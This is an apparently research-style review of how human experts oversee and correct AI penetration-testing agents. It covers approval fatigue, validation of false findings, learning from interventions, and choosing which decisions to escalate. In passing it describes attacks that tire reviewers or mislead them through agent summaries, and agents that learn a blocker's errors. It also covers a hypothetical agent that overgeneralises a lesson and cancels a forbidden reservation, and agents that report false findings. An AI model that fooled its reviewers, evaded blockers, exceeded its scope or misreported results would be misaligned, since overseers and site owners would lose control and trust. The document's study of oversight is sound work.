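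Watching the agent takes as many hours as the test lasts. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour for the use of language models alone, compared with about $60 for a professional tester. Paying the watcher the professional's rate would bring the total to about $78 an hour, without counting the IT staff. Students may cost less, and one watcher might manage several agents, though probably with less attention to each.

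### Checking what the agent reports

ARTEMIS outperformed most of the professionals but also made more false reports. The counts of valid findings here are calculated from Lin and colleagues' published percentages.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 |
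| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 |

The version with a mixture of models came second overall on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. Three other agents found nothing: two refused the task, and one got stuck during reconnaissance. The sample is small, and the test was easier than a real attack because the IT staff knew about it and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. The models are also older than those available now. Even so, only 2 of the professionals' 71 findings were false, compared with 14 of the agents' 41.

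In one false report, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had answered "200 OK", which usually means success, but had only sent the agent back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. A stop button would not have helped, because the login attempt was harmless and only the conclusion was wrong. The report got through even though ARTEMIS has a component that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it, so an automatic check doesn't remove the need for a human validator.

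A validator who sees only the agent's reports can't tell what the agent missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control tool called TinyPilot, but ARTEMIS reported minor configuration errors in the same tool and moved on. To spot such gaps on the booking site, the expert would need to compare the list of findings with the list of pages and functions in scope.

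A survey of practitioners suggests that this checking is a large part of the work. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security testing software, surveyed 158 practitioners for *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*. Of those who use AI to generate findings, 87.8% said the findings need significant manual validation. The company advertises its own AI tester as producing "zero false positives", so it benefits when customers doubt other tools. Its survey also measures opinion, unlike the university study, which counted errors.

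### Taking over and giving directions

In a takeover, the expert redirects the agent or does part of the work herself before handing it back. Some commercial agent platforms already support this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the operator only to confirm an action, and the other gives the operator control to change the details or add information before the action goes ahead.

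*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much human direction helps an agent complete attacks. The benchmark has 33 tasks, of which 22 are teaching exercises and 11 use vulnerabilities found in real software. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, worked alone in one version. In the other, a person gave it one sub-task at a time, such as finding the target's active services, and read its report before choosing the next. The person could also tell the agent to correct a mistake.

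| Tasks | Working alone | With human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching exercises (22) | 27% | 59% |
| Real vulnerabilities (11) | 9% | 73% |
| All (33) | 21% | 64% |

Some of the improvement may have come from how the system divided the work. It cleared the agent's memory after each sub-task and kept only a short report, which Gioacchini and colleagues think helped the agent concentrate. The results are also from 2024, well before today's models.

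Newer results are less consistent. Mamun and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks when they followed an expert's plan than when they wrote their own or worked without one. All the agents still failed often, commonly because they got commands wrong or mishandled passwords. In *PentestEval* (2025), PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of attempts when a person carried out its commands and 31% when software did. Two fully autonomous systems succeeded in 3% and 6%.

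In Tang, Janis and colleagues' *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), human involvement often slowed the AI down. The researchers gave an AI assistant to 41 participants in a live 24-hour competition and ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent would have finished second among the human teams, at a cost of $96.32. Participants got poor answers when their requests were vague or left out important details, a problem the autonomous agents avoided by writing their own instructions. Most participants were undergraduates and only three rated as experts, so an experienced tester might well do better.

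The older version of PentestGPT finished only one of the three practice machines that the autonomous version solved. The model and the rest of the design had changed too, so Lovelace and colleagues don't attribute the difference to autonomy. The person who typed the older version's commands provided no oversight, because they had to run whatever the model proposed and could not correct it.

Comparing success rates across years is also risky because the tests have changed. He and colleagues calculate that the average of the best reported results fell from 30% in 2023 to below 15% in 2025–2026, as researchers moved from capture-the-flag exercises to more realistic tasks. The 2023 average comes from a single benchmark. By 2026, human direction seems to help an agent when an expert supplies a good plan, and to hinder it when a novice has to phrase every request. However, these experiments measured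 how many attacks succeeded, and a person who helps an agent break in may do nothing to keep it within the scope of the test.

### How well do people judge?

All these arrangements assume that the expert notices when something is wrong. The expert may miss problems because of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or approval fatigue, which is the loss of attention from answering a long series of requests. Analysts who watch for intrusions have a similar problem with alarms, called alert fatigue.

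Anthropic tested approval fatigue in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

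Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have made little difference, because the testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default in its product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A security expert protecting a client's website knows more and has more reason to look carefully. But she would still face a long series of mostly harmless requests, and the testers' attention declined under those conditions.

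Usage data is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands, though they may just have more preferences about plans.

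Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study of how users supervise Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic describes this growing use of automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". A summary on the website jc-aiwiki reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Users seem to replace approval with monitoring as they gain experience.

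Users may also approve an agent's requests for reasons other than trust. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision alone in future. An agent that learns from its operator could wrongly treat approvals she gave out of fatigue as her preferences. Time pressure had a similar effect in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, where teams planned to cooperate with the assistant but increasingly handed it whole tasks.

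Participants in Yan's study who judged every action took an average of 142 seconds for all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, the booking company's expert could get through all 200 decisions in under half an hour. The log would show that a human had approved every request, but she would have had almost no time to check what each one did.

Asking her about fewer decisions could therefore make the test safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, but does not test it on people. A rough calculation with the rates from Anthropic's study shows the same effect. Suppose that 10 of the 200 decisions would cause harm and that they are spread evenly through the day. If the expert reviews everything, catching 17% of the harmful decisions among the first 50 and 5% afterwards, she stops 0.8 of them on average. If she reviews only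 20 decisions, the result depends on how well the agent chooses them. She stops an average of 0.17 harmful decisions if the 20 are chosen at random, but 0.85 if they include five of the harmful ones, which is slightly more than she would stop by reviewing all 200, in a tenth of the time.

An attacker could also exploit the expert's habits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a stranger could post a review on the booking site that misleads the agent and, through the agent's summary, the expert.

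*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several remedies. A colleague can plant known errors among the requests to see whether the reviewer notices them. Reviewers can rotate between tasks, or do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. The person who approves an action should also not benefit from it. At the booking company, the same expert directs the test and validates its findings, and her firm may look better if it reports more of them. Having a second person check a sample of her decisions would be a fairly inexpensive improvement.

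### Should the expert still approve individual actions?

Few penetration testers seem ready to leave the agent unsupervised. According to IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026), Cobalt found that 98% of the testers it surveyed use AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. Cobalt's chief technology officer suggested that the 2% "probably aren't the best pen testers". Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey also doesn't show that testers want to approve every step, because those who reject unsupervised attacks may be happy with a plan review and a stop button.

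The argument against having a person approve each action is that nobody can carefully answer hundreds of requests a day, and people who try soon stop reading them. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) applies this to companies that will soon run thousands of agents. Automated checks don't get tired, and Anthropic found fewer serious accidents with them. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, a model did the grading, and users who choose different settings may also do different work.

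However, even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a live test may involve many such changes. Its automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, but a penetration testing agent attacks someone else's system on purpose. A general check might therefore block much of the authorised work. Similarly, the model provider's restrictions interrupted some of Lovelace and colleagues' early trials, before they obtained special access for security work. A general check might also miss a request that looks harmless but breaks a particular owner's rules. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action blocked the most unrequested ones, which suggests that individual approval can work over a short series of 18 actions.

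Developers can require even a capable agent to get approval for some actions. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from its capability. The testing firm could let its agent explore freely but require it to get permission before doing anything that might alter a customer's booking.

The evidence favours keeping individual approval for a small number of serious actions and using other controls for the rest. For the booking site, software could block all the agent's access to the payment provider, and a second person with a stop button could watch for trouble. The expert could use the time for five judgements to review the day's plan, and make ten judgements about actions that might change real data and five about findings or lessons. The agent would still make most doubtful decisions itself,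 including any harmful ones it mistakes for routine.

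## How do an expert's corrections change what the agent does next?

When the expert refuses a request on the booking site, the agent drops that request. Its later behaviour changes only if the system also uses the refusal, for example by storing it as a lesson, adjusting a number or retraining the model. Each of these turns one judgement into a rule for cases the expert hasn't seen.

### Approving an action and approving an update

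Suppose that on day three the agent asks to cancel a reservation it made from a test account. The expert rightly approves, and the cancellation does no harm. The agent then stores the lesson "the owner permits cancellations", which the expert never sees. On day four the agent finds a flaw that lets it open a stranger's reservation. It consults the lesson and cancels that reservation, which the scope of the test forbids.

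A harmful action can also lead to a useful update. The burst of searches slowed the site, but it taught the agent a useful lesson about the request rate. An expert therefore can't judge an update by whether the action behind it went well.

Before approving an update, the expert has to predict when the agent will use it and what effect it will have, whereas for an action she has to know only what the request will do to the site now. After day three, the agent still faces about 1,400 doubtful decisions. If the lesson about cancellations affects only 2% of them, that is 28 decisions.

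Synack's *The Role of Agentic AI in Penetration Testing* separates the human duty to authorise destructive or high-impact tests from the duty to approve any change to the model or policy that affects the agent's behaviour. Synack, which sells penetration tests, recommends against letting an agent retrain itself without human review and tests. It recommends retraining offline and trying the new version in simulation before putting it into use, but reports no results for these recommendations. The agents it describes also remember operator feedback and reuse approaches that worked, but Synack doesn't specify whether a new note in memory counts as a policy change. For the booking site it should, since one note was enough to cause the forbidden cancellation.

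### Why copying the expert isn't enough

The simplest way to learn from an expert, called behavioural cloning, is to record her work and train the agent to choose the same action in the same situation. Her records don't show how to recover from mistakes she never made, which may be why imitation alone didn't help in the Pentest-R1 experiment. Over a long task, the agent's mistakes can add up quickly.

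Let ε be the agent's chance of a mistake at each step in situations typical of the expert's work, and let T be the number of steps in the task. Each mistaken step costs 1. In the worst case, the agent never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, and the chance of it happening at that step is at most ε. Adding up the steps gives

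ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the sum is 50.5 mistaken steps. The bound that researchers usually quote is the simpler εT², which here equals 100 and so rules out nothing in a task of 100 steps. Both figures are pessimistic. If the agent has exactly a 1% chance of going wrong at each familiar step and never recovers, the expected number of mistaken steps is about 37. That is still a poor result for an agent that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time.

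Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's advice on the situations that the agent itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy, usually on records of the expert's own work.
2. Let the agent attempt the task and record every situation it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may make some of the decisions.
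3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier examples.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the agent reaches an unfamiliar error page in one round, the next policy has an example of how to get back. The expected extra cost is now about uεT plus a small constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action wastes only one step, u is 1, so with ε = 0.01 and T = 100 the agent makes about 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistaken step.

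This result holds only if the 1% error rate applies in the situations that the agent reaches, which is harder to achieve than 1% on the expert's own records. It also requires enough rounds of training, a task that stays the same between rounds, and reliable answers from the expert, who may be tired or wrong, as the previous section described.

The assumption about u matters most on a live site. If one wrong password locks an account that the agent needs for the next 50 steps, u is about 50, and the bound rises from 1 back to 50. Later advice doesn't help if the expert can't repair the mistake either. DAgger therefore offers the least protection against the irreversible errors that a site owner fears most.

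DAgger can work very well when mistakes do little harm. Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game. An agent that only copied good driving barely improved with more examples, because one good lap looks much like another. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

The booking company couldn't follow the procedure exactly as written. In later rounds the agent acts before the expert answers, so on a live site the agent's mistakes would affect customers. A run of 100 steps also requires 100 answers from the expert, which is as many judgements as she makes in five days.

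### Learning from interventions

An expert can watch and take over when something looks wrong, instead of labelling every step. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) adapted the DAgger algorithm this way for a self-driving car. The human driver decides when to take control, and the system adds examples only from the periods when the human is driving. This is safer than the original procedure, and the examples are better because people find it hard to say how they would steer while the system is steering.

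In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a reinforcement learning agent learn to play Atari games and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe, which they defined separately for each game. The system substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. A second model, the "blocker", learned from the person's decisions which actions to block. After about four hours, it took over from the person and the agent carried on learning.

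When the forbidden actions were easy to recognise, the blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agent still learned to play. An agent given penalties but no blocker kept causing catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned from the penalties. This is a good reason to keep the blocker in place even after the agent seems to have learned the rule.

The results were worse in Road Runner, where the agent wasn't supposed to lose a life on the first level. The danger there is harder to recognise, and the blocker reduced deaths but didn't eliminate them. The agent also found situations that the blocker misjudged. An agent rewarded for getting past a blocker will tend to discover the blocker's errors, and a penetration testing agent's job is to find ways past barriers.

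Saunders and colleagues also concluded that their method would need too much human labour to be feasible in more complex environments. To train a blocker, the person must see enough harmful actions, which may be rare. Suppose 5% of the doubtful decisions on the booking site are harmful and the expert reviews 20 at random each day. She would see about one harmful decision a day, or about ten over the whole engagement.

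Later methods get more information out of each intervention. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats each intervention as a negative reward, so the agent learns to avoid whatever led up to it and doesn't have to copy what the person did next. In robot experiments, this beat methods similar to DAgger, especially when the person wasn't very good at the task. A penetration tester may similarly recognise a dangerous sequence of requests without knowing the best alternative. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines human corrections with the robot's own trial and error. Robots trained this way reached nearly perfect success rates on difficult assembly tasks after one to two and a half hours of practice.

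A robot arm can usually try again with the same parts, so these results show that corrections can teach efficiently, but not that learning from them is safe on a live system.

All these methods also need a rule for cases where the expert says nothing. If she is watching and doesn't intervene, that is weak evidence that the action was acceptable. But on the booking site, she never sees 180 of the day's 200 doubtful decisions. Recording those as approvals would mostly teach the agent to repeat what it already does. The log should distinguish decisions she saw and accepted from decisions nobody reviewed.

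### One correction in Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft gives the clearest public account of how updates to a commercial security agent are approved, describing each step by which an analyst can change the agent's later verdicts. Its Security Alert Triage Agent, formerly the Phishing Triage Agent, judges alerts and doesn't attack anything. It decides whether an alert is a real threat (a "true positive") or a false alarm (a "false positive"), then closes false alarms itself and leaves real threats open for an analyst.

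In an invented case, an employee reports an email about health insurance as suspicious. The agent judges it harmless and closes the alert. An analyst knows that the company's insurer sends email from only one address, and this email came from another. She changes the classification to "true positive" and writes down her reason.

If she simply saves the change, Microsoft's system records her reason for audit purposes but doesn't add it to the agent's memory. To teach the agent, she has to select a separate option. She can then preview the lesson the agent would draw from her words. The system also checks whether her feedback is relevant to this email and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback on a similar one. If she is satisfied, she saves the lesson to memory.

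When a similar email arrives, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict. Other evidence can outweigh the lesson, so a bad lesson is less dangerous than a bad fixed rule would be, but the analyst also can't be sure that the agent will follow a good lesson.

The preview matters because an analyst can be right about an email and still teach the agent something false. One of Microsoft's examples of bad feedback is "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing". That might describe the reported email, but it would make the agent flag many ordinary company announcements. Another bad example treats an email as legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone, a rule an attacker could satisfy by writing a cheerful subject. Microsoft recommends naming specific details, such as the exact address that a sender must use.

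Even a specific lesson can be wrong if the analyst lacks the relevant knowledge. One of Microsoft's examples of good feedback treats any email that requests a billing transaction in its subject line as phishing. This would be correct at a company with that policy, but a company that receives its invoices by email could have legitimate ones marked as phishing. The conflict check might miss the mistake because it compares the lesson with previous feedback, and there may be none on that subject. A more informative preview would also apply the proposed lesson to last month's emails and list every verdict that would change.

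To teach the agent, an analyst needs at least the permissions it has. For email, these include permission to manage alerts and read message content, according to Microsoft. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a June notice limiting the agent's access to only emails associated with alerts, so an analyst may now need less access to teach it. Only a Security Administrator can reject feedback that is already in use. The agent stops using rejected feedback, but the feedback stays on record for auditing.

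This arrangement makes it easier to add a lesson than to remove one. The analyst who writes a correction can also approve the resulting lesson, and the documented steps don't require a colleague to check it. If she later notices that the lesson was too broad, she needs an administrator to remove it. This restriction stops analysts from deleting each other's lessons, but when new feedback conflicts with an old lesson that was wrong, an analyst without the administrator role can only rewrite her feedback, leave it out of the agent's memory or ask for help.

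According to Microsoft's documentation, analysts can teach the agent through feedback on email and collaboration alerts, but not on the identity and cloud alerts it also handles in some cases. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that its Triage Agent could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security product. If this is the same agent and the limit on feedback still applies, its coverage has grown faster than analysts' ability to correct it.

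The documentation reports that the agent improved triage accuracy in controlled evaluations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons. The process is a useful design for approving updates, though there is no evidence yet of how much those updates help.

### Putting a limit on each correction

Feedback can also change a number within a fixed range. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that includes such a mechanism and ranks security incidents (groups of related alerts) by urgency. This evidence, too, comes from handling alerts, not from penetration testing.

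The system breaks each incident into components, such as its severity, the detector that raised the alert and the attack technique. Rarer components add more to the score. A component's basic rarity value is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of past incidents and n is the number containing that component. With 99,999 past incidents, a component found in 99 of them would get about 6.9, while one found in half would get about 0.7. Repeated appearances within one incident also raise the score, but by less each time. Microsoft's researchers can adjust the values of particular components, mostly to reduce the influence of noisy ones.

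A customer's preferences then enter as one more multiplier:

score = sum over components of λ(c) × w(c)

- w(c) is what component c would contribute without feedback from this customer.
- λ(c) is the customer's weight for that component. It starts at 1 and must stay between 0.5 and 2.

An analyst can vote for the system to surface a component more often (y = +1) or less often (y = −1). The update works on the logarithm of the weight, z = log λ:

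z ← clip(z + ηy), with η = log(2)/6

where "clip" keeps z between log(0.5) and log(2). The weight starts at 1, so z starts at 0. After k consecutive positive votes, and before the weight reaches its cap, z = k × log(2)/6. Undoing the logarithm gives

λ = 2^(k/6)

Each positive vote therefore multiplies the weight by 2^(1/6), or about 1.12. Three positive votes raise it to about 1.41 and six raise it to 2, but a seventh has no effect. Three negative votes lower the weight to about 0.71, and six lower it to 0.5.

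Using logarithms means that it takes as many votes to halve the weight as to double it. If each vote added or subtracted 1/6 instead, a weight of 1 would need six votes to double but only three to halve. The cap also makes a long run of positive votes easier to reverse. After 20 positive votes in a row, the weight is still 2, and six negative votes return it to 1. Without the cap, it would be about 5 after those six negative votes.

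The range also limits the total effect of feedback. Each component's contribution can at most double or halve, so the same is true of an incident's total score. If one incident scores more than four times as high as another before any feedback, no combination of votes can reverse their order. An analyst who misuses the buttons can therefore reorder incidents of similar urgency, but can't push a severe attack below a trivial one that scored that much lower.

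Votes can still generalise too far. "High severity" is a component, so a vote about one irritating high-severity incident would affect every other incident with that label. Six votes from one person would also change a weight as much as six votes from different people, unless the system limits repeated votes.

Freitas and colleagues tested this mechanism in the backend but did not enable it in the product, so their main results measure the ranking without it. Across 1,000 customer organisations, the system's ten highest-ranked incidents matched the experts' top ten 92.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for sorting by severity. These results do not measure whether analysts' votes would improve or worsen the ranking.

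### Which kind of update suits a live test?

The three ways of storing a correction differ in how easily people can inspect, limit and reverse it.

| | Text lesson | Bounded weight | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting it | Anyone can read it, but the model may apply it unexpectedly | The formula gives its exact effect on the score | People have to infer the change by testing the new model |
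| Limiting it | The wording can name a page, an action or an end date, if the model respects it | The range limits it automatically | Training can limit the size of each step, but unrelated behaviour may still change |
| Reversing it | Delete the lesson | Return the weight to 1 | Restore an earlier model, which also loses whatever else it learned since |

Unlike the other two methods, retraining can combine thousands of corrections into a skill that nobody could write down. The theory behind DAgger also applies to an agent that retrains on all its accumulated examples, whereas an agent that reads lessons in its prompt has no comparable guarantee. But retraining is hard to review in an evening, and a ten-day test with 200 judgements provides little training data.

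Bounded weights are suitable for setting priorities. The testing firm could give each part of the booking site a weight and let the expert's votes influence where the agent looks next. But weights can't express an instruction such as "no more than two requests a second", and they are unsuitable for prohibitions. Halving the weight on contacting the payment provider would still leave the agent free to contact it, so the firewall should continue to block that contact.

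Text lessons are probably the best choice for most corrections during a live test, provided that someone approves each one before the agent can use it. The expert would see the proposed wording next to the action that prompted it. She could narrow "the owner permits cancellations" to "the agent may cancel reservations that it made from the test accounts during this engagement". Each lesson she reviews takes one of the about five judgements she has a day for findings and lessons together.

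Lessons that only make the agent more cautious also need this review, since "leave the search page alone" was one of them. A reasonable compromise is to apply a cautious lesson immediately but delete it at the end of the day unless the expert confirms it.

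## How should the agent choose which cases to put to a human?

The expert can judge 20 of the 200 doubtful decisions the agent faces on the booking site each day, so it matters which 20 she sees. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases a human should label. Most of this research tries to teach a model as much as possible from few labels. On a live site, the expert's answers also have to prevent harm, and the decisions that would teach the agent most are often different from the ones that could do the most damage.

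### A pool or a stream

In pool-based active learning, the learner ranks a whole collection of cases and asks a human about the highest-ranked ones. In stream-based active learning, it decides whether to ask about each case as it arrives. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), pools are more common in applied work but less suited to systems with limited memory and processing power.

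On the booking site, the findings awaiting validation in the evening form a pool. The agent's requests during the day form a stream, because a login session may expire before anyone has compared them all. The agent can turn part of the stream into a pool by setting doubtful actions aside and testing other pages until the expert next opens her queue.

### Choosing the cases that teach most

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases on which the model is least sure. One measure of this is entropy:

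H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to verdict y on case x, and the sum runs over all possible verdicts. Two equally likely verdicts give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. Another measure is the margin between the two most likely verdicts:

M(x) = p(y₁|x) − p(y₂|x)

The learner asks about the case with the highest entropy or the smallest margin. Both rules rank cases the same way when there are two possible verdicts, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose an odd error message could mean a serious flaw, a minor flaw or nothing. A message with probabilities of 48%, 47% and 5% has a margin of 0.01 and an entropy of 1.24 bits, while one with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% has a wider margin of 0.10 but a higher entropy of 1.57 bits.

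These rules are simple but hard to beat. *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023), which covers tabular data, notes that earlier benchmarks also found uncertainty sampling a strong baseline for most pool-based problems. But some of the most uncertain cases are outliers, as *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) points out. A garbled error page that will never appear again could rank as the most uncertain case and teach the agent nothing useful.

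Several models can also vote on each case, and the learner then asks about the cases that divide them. If V(y) of C models vote for verdict y, the vote entropy is

−Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C)

An agent can ask a human for help when several models disagree about a case. Vote entropy measures this disagreement, and for five models it is 0.97 bits when they split three to two and 0 when they all agree. This method works only if the models make different mistakes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to predict whether coding agents would complete 100 software tasks. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A system that asked for help only when the models disagreed would have missed most of the errors.

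Diversity rules stop the learner from spending its questions on near-copies. *Learning to Sample* (2019) illustrates the problem with two classes of unequal size: uncertainty sampling picks cases that resemble each other, while random sampling picks very few from the smaller class. A common remedy is to choose the case furthest from everything already chosen:

next case = the x with the largest value of min d(x, s), taken over all s in S

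where S is the set of chosen cases and d measures how different two cases are. If 15 of the booking site's most uncertain decisions concern the same search filter, the expert should probably see one or two of them.

A more general approach is to estimate what an answer is worth. In one version, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the agent selects the question q whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most:

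expected gain(q) = H(θ) − average of H(θ | answer to q)

θ is what the agent wants to know, such as what the owner permits, and the average runs over the possible answers. The agent asks only if the gain exceeds the cost of interrupting someone. The best question may therefore concern something other than the most uncertain item. "May the agent cancel reservations that it made from test accounts?" could settle dozens of later decisions, while a question about one strange page settles one.

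### Choosing the cases that could do most damage

None of these measures includes the cost of a mistake. Suppose the agent is considering a harmless scan of the booking site and a write to the company's own payment database, which is separate from the excluded payment provider. It has a 45% chance of being wrong about the scan, which would waste £10 of time, and a 3% chance of being wrong about the write, which would cost £50,000. A review by the expert costs £40.

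| | Harmless scan | Write to the payment database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 45% | 3% |
| Loss from an error | £10 | £50,000 |
| Entropy | 0.99 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Expected loss | £4.50 | £1,500 |

An agent that selects cases by entropy or margin will ask a human about the scan and carry out the write unsupervised. An agent that selects by expected loss, which is the chance of error p multiplied by the loss L, will instead ask about the write and run the scan unsupervised. Reviewing the scan would cost nearly nine times as much as it could save.

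For a reviewer who may miss the error, the rule is to ask when

p × L × d > c

where d is the chance that the review prevents the loss and c is the cost of the review. For the write, the review pays if d is above 2.7%. Even the tired testers in Anthropic's study, who refused about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, would pass that test.

By the same calculation, if the expert always catches the mistake, reviewing the write is worth its cost whenever p, the chance of error, is above £40/£50,000, or 0.08%. This is a version of Chow's rule from 1970, under which a classifier should decline to answer when its chance of error exceeds a threshold set by the costs. The agent's estimate of 3% could be more than 30 times too high without changing the decision. A bad estimate of the loss is more serious, because the agent would skip the review if it put the loss at £10 instead of £50,000.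 The owner should therefore supply the losses, perhaps in a short table covering each kind of action, and the agent should estimate only the chance of error.

Selecting cases for learning is still useful when one answer applies to many later cases. If the doubt about the scan will come up 30 times during the test and one answer settles it, the review could save up to 30 × £4.50 = £135. It would cover its cost from the ninth occurrence. The saving depends on the agent learning the right lesson from the answer, so update approval matters here too.

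### From 200 cases to 20

Suppose the agent records the expected loss of all 200 doubtful decisions on the first day, and the 20th highest is £130. If later days are similar, the agent can ask about every decision at or above £130, which would use all 20 of the expert's judgements. The expert's limited hours set this threshold. A review costs £40, so a second reviewer could profitably check many of the decisions between £40 and £130. If the expert keeps ten judgements for plans, findings and lessons, the threshold rises to the tenth highest value.

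A fixed threshold won't produce exactly 20 questions every day. If each decision independently has a 10% chance of reaching £130, more than 20 will reach it on about 44% of days. On those days, the agent should hold the extra actions until the next day or skip them. If it went ahead without asking because the queue was full, it would take some of its most dangerous actions without human review.

The timing of a question also affects its value. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that two situations can carry the same risk of failure even though a quick question would prevent the failure in only one of them. For example, an expert can stop the agent from sending a request that may lock a customer's account, but once the agent has sent it, her answer can no longer prevent the lock, even though the risk to the customer may be just as high. The calculation should therefore count only losses that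 she can still prevent, and the agent should ask before it acts.

### When the expert knows no more than the agent

A high expected loss is a poor reason to ask someone who would make the same mistake. Learning to defer is a method that trains the agent's decisions and its choice of when to hand over together, taking the expert's own errors into account. The aim is to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) [ℓ(m(x), y) + c]

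- f(x) is the agent's decision on case x, m(x) is the expert's, and y is the correct one.
- r(x) is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it decides alone.
- ℓ is the loss from a decision, and c is the cost of asking.

The agent should defer when its own expected loss is higher than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the expert has a 1% chance of misjudging the write to the payment database, her expected loss is £500, or £540 with the £40 fee, well below the agent's £1,500. If she knows the database no better than the agent and also errs 3% of the time, asking her raises the total from £1,500 to £1,540. One of the company's engineers might know the database better, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems that choose among several experts with different costs. The agent could also leave the write out of the test.

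The formula is hard to optimise directly because r jumps between 0 and 1, so researchers train on a smoother substitute. Some plausible substitutes lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced a "consistent" substitute, which means that minimising it gives the best possible combination of agent and expert if the model is flexible enough to represent any rule. Real models are more limited, and according to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later work showed that training on the early consistent substitutes can miss a perfect solution even when the limited model contains one. The paper proposes substitutes that fix this.

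These results guarantee where training ends up given enough data, but they give no error rate for an agent with 200 expert judgements. They also assume that future cases resemble the training cases and that the expert's accuracy stays the same. The first assumption fails when the booking site gets new code, and the second fails when the expert is tired.

### Can the agent estimate its own chance of error?

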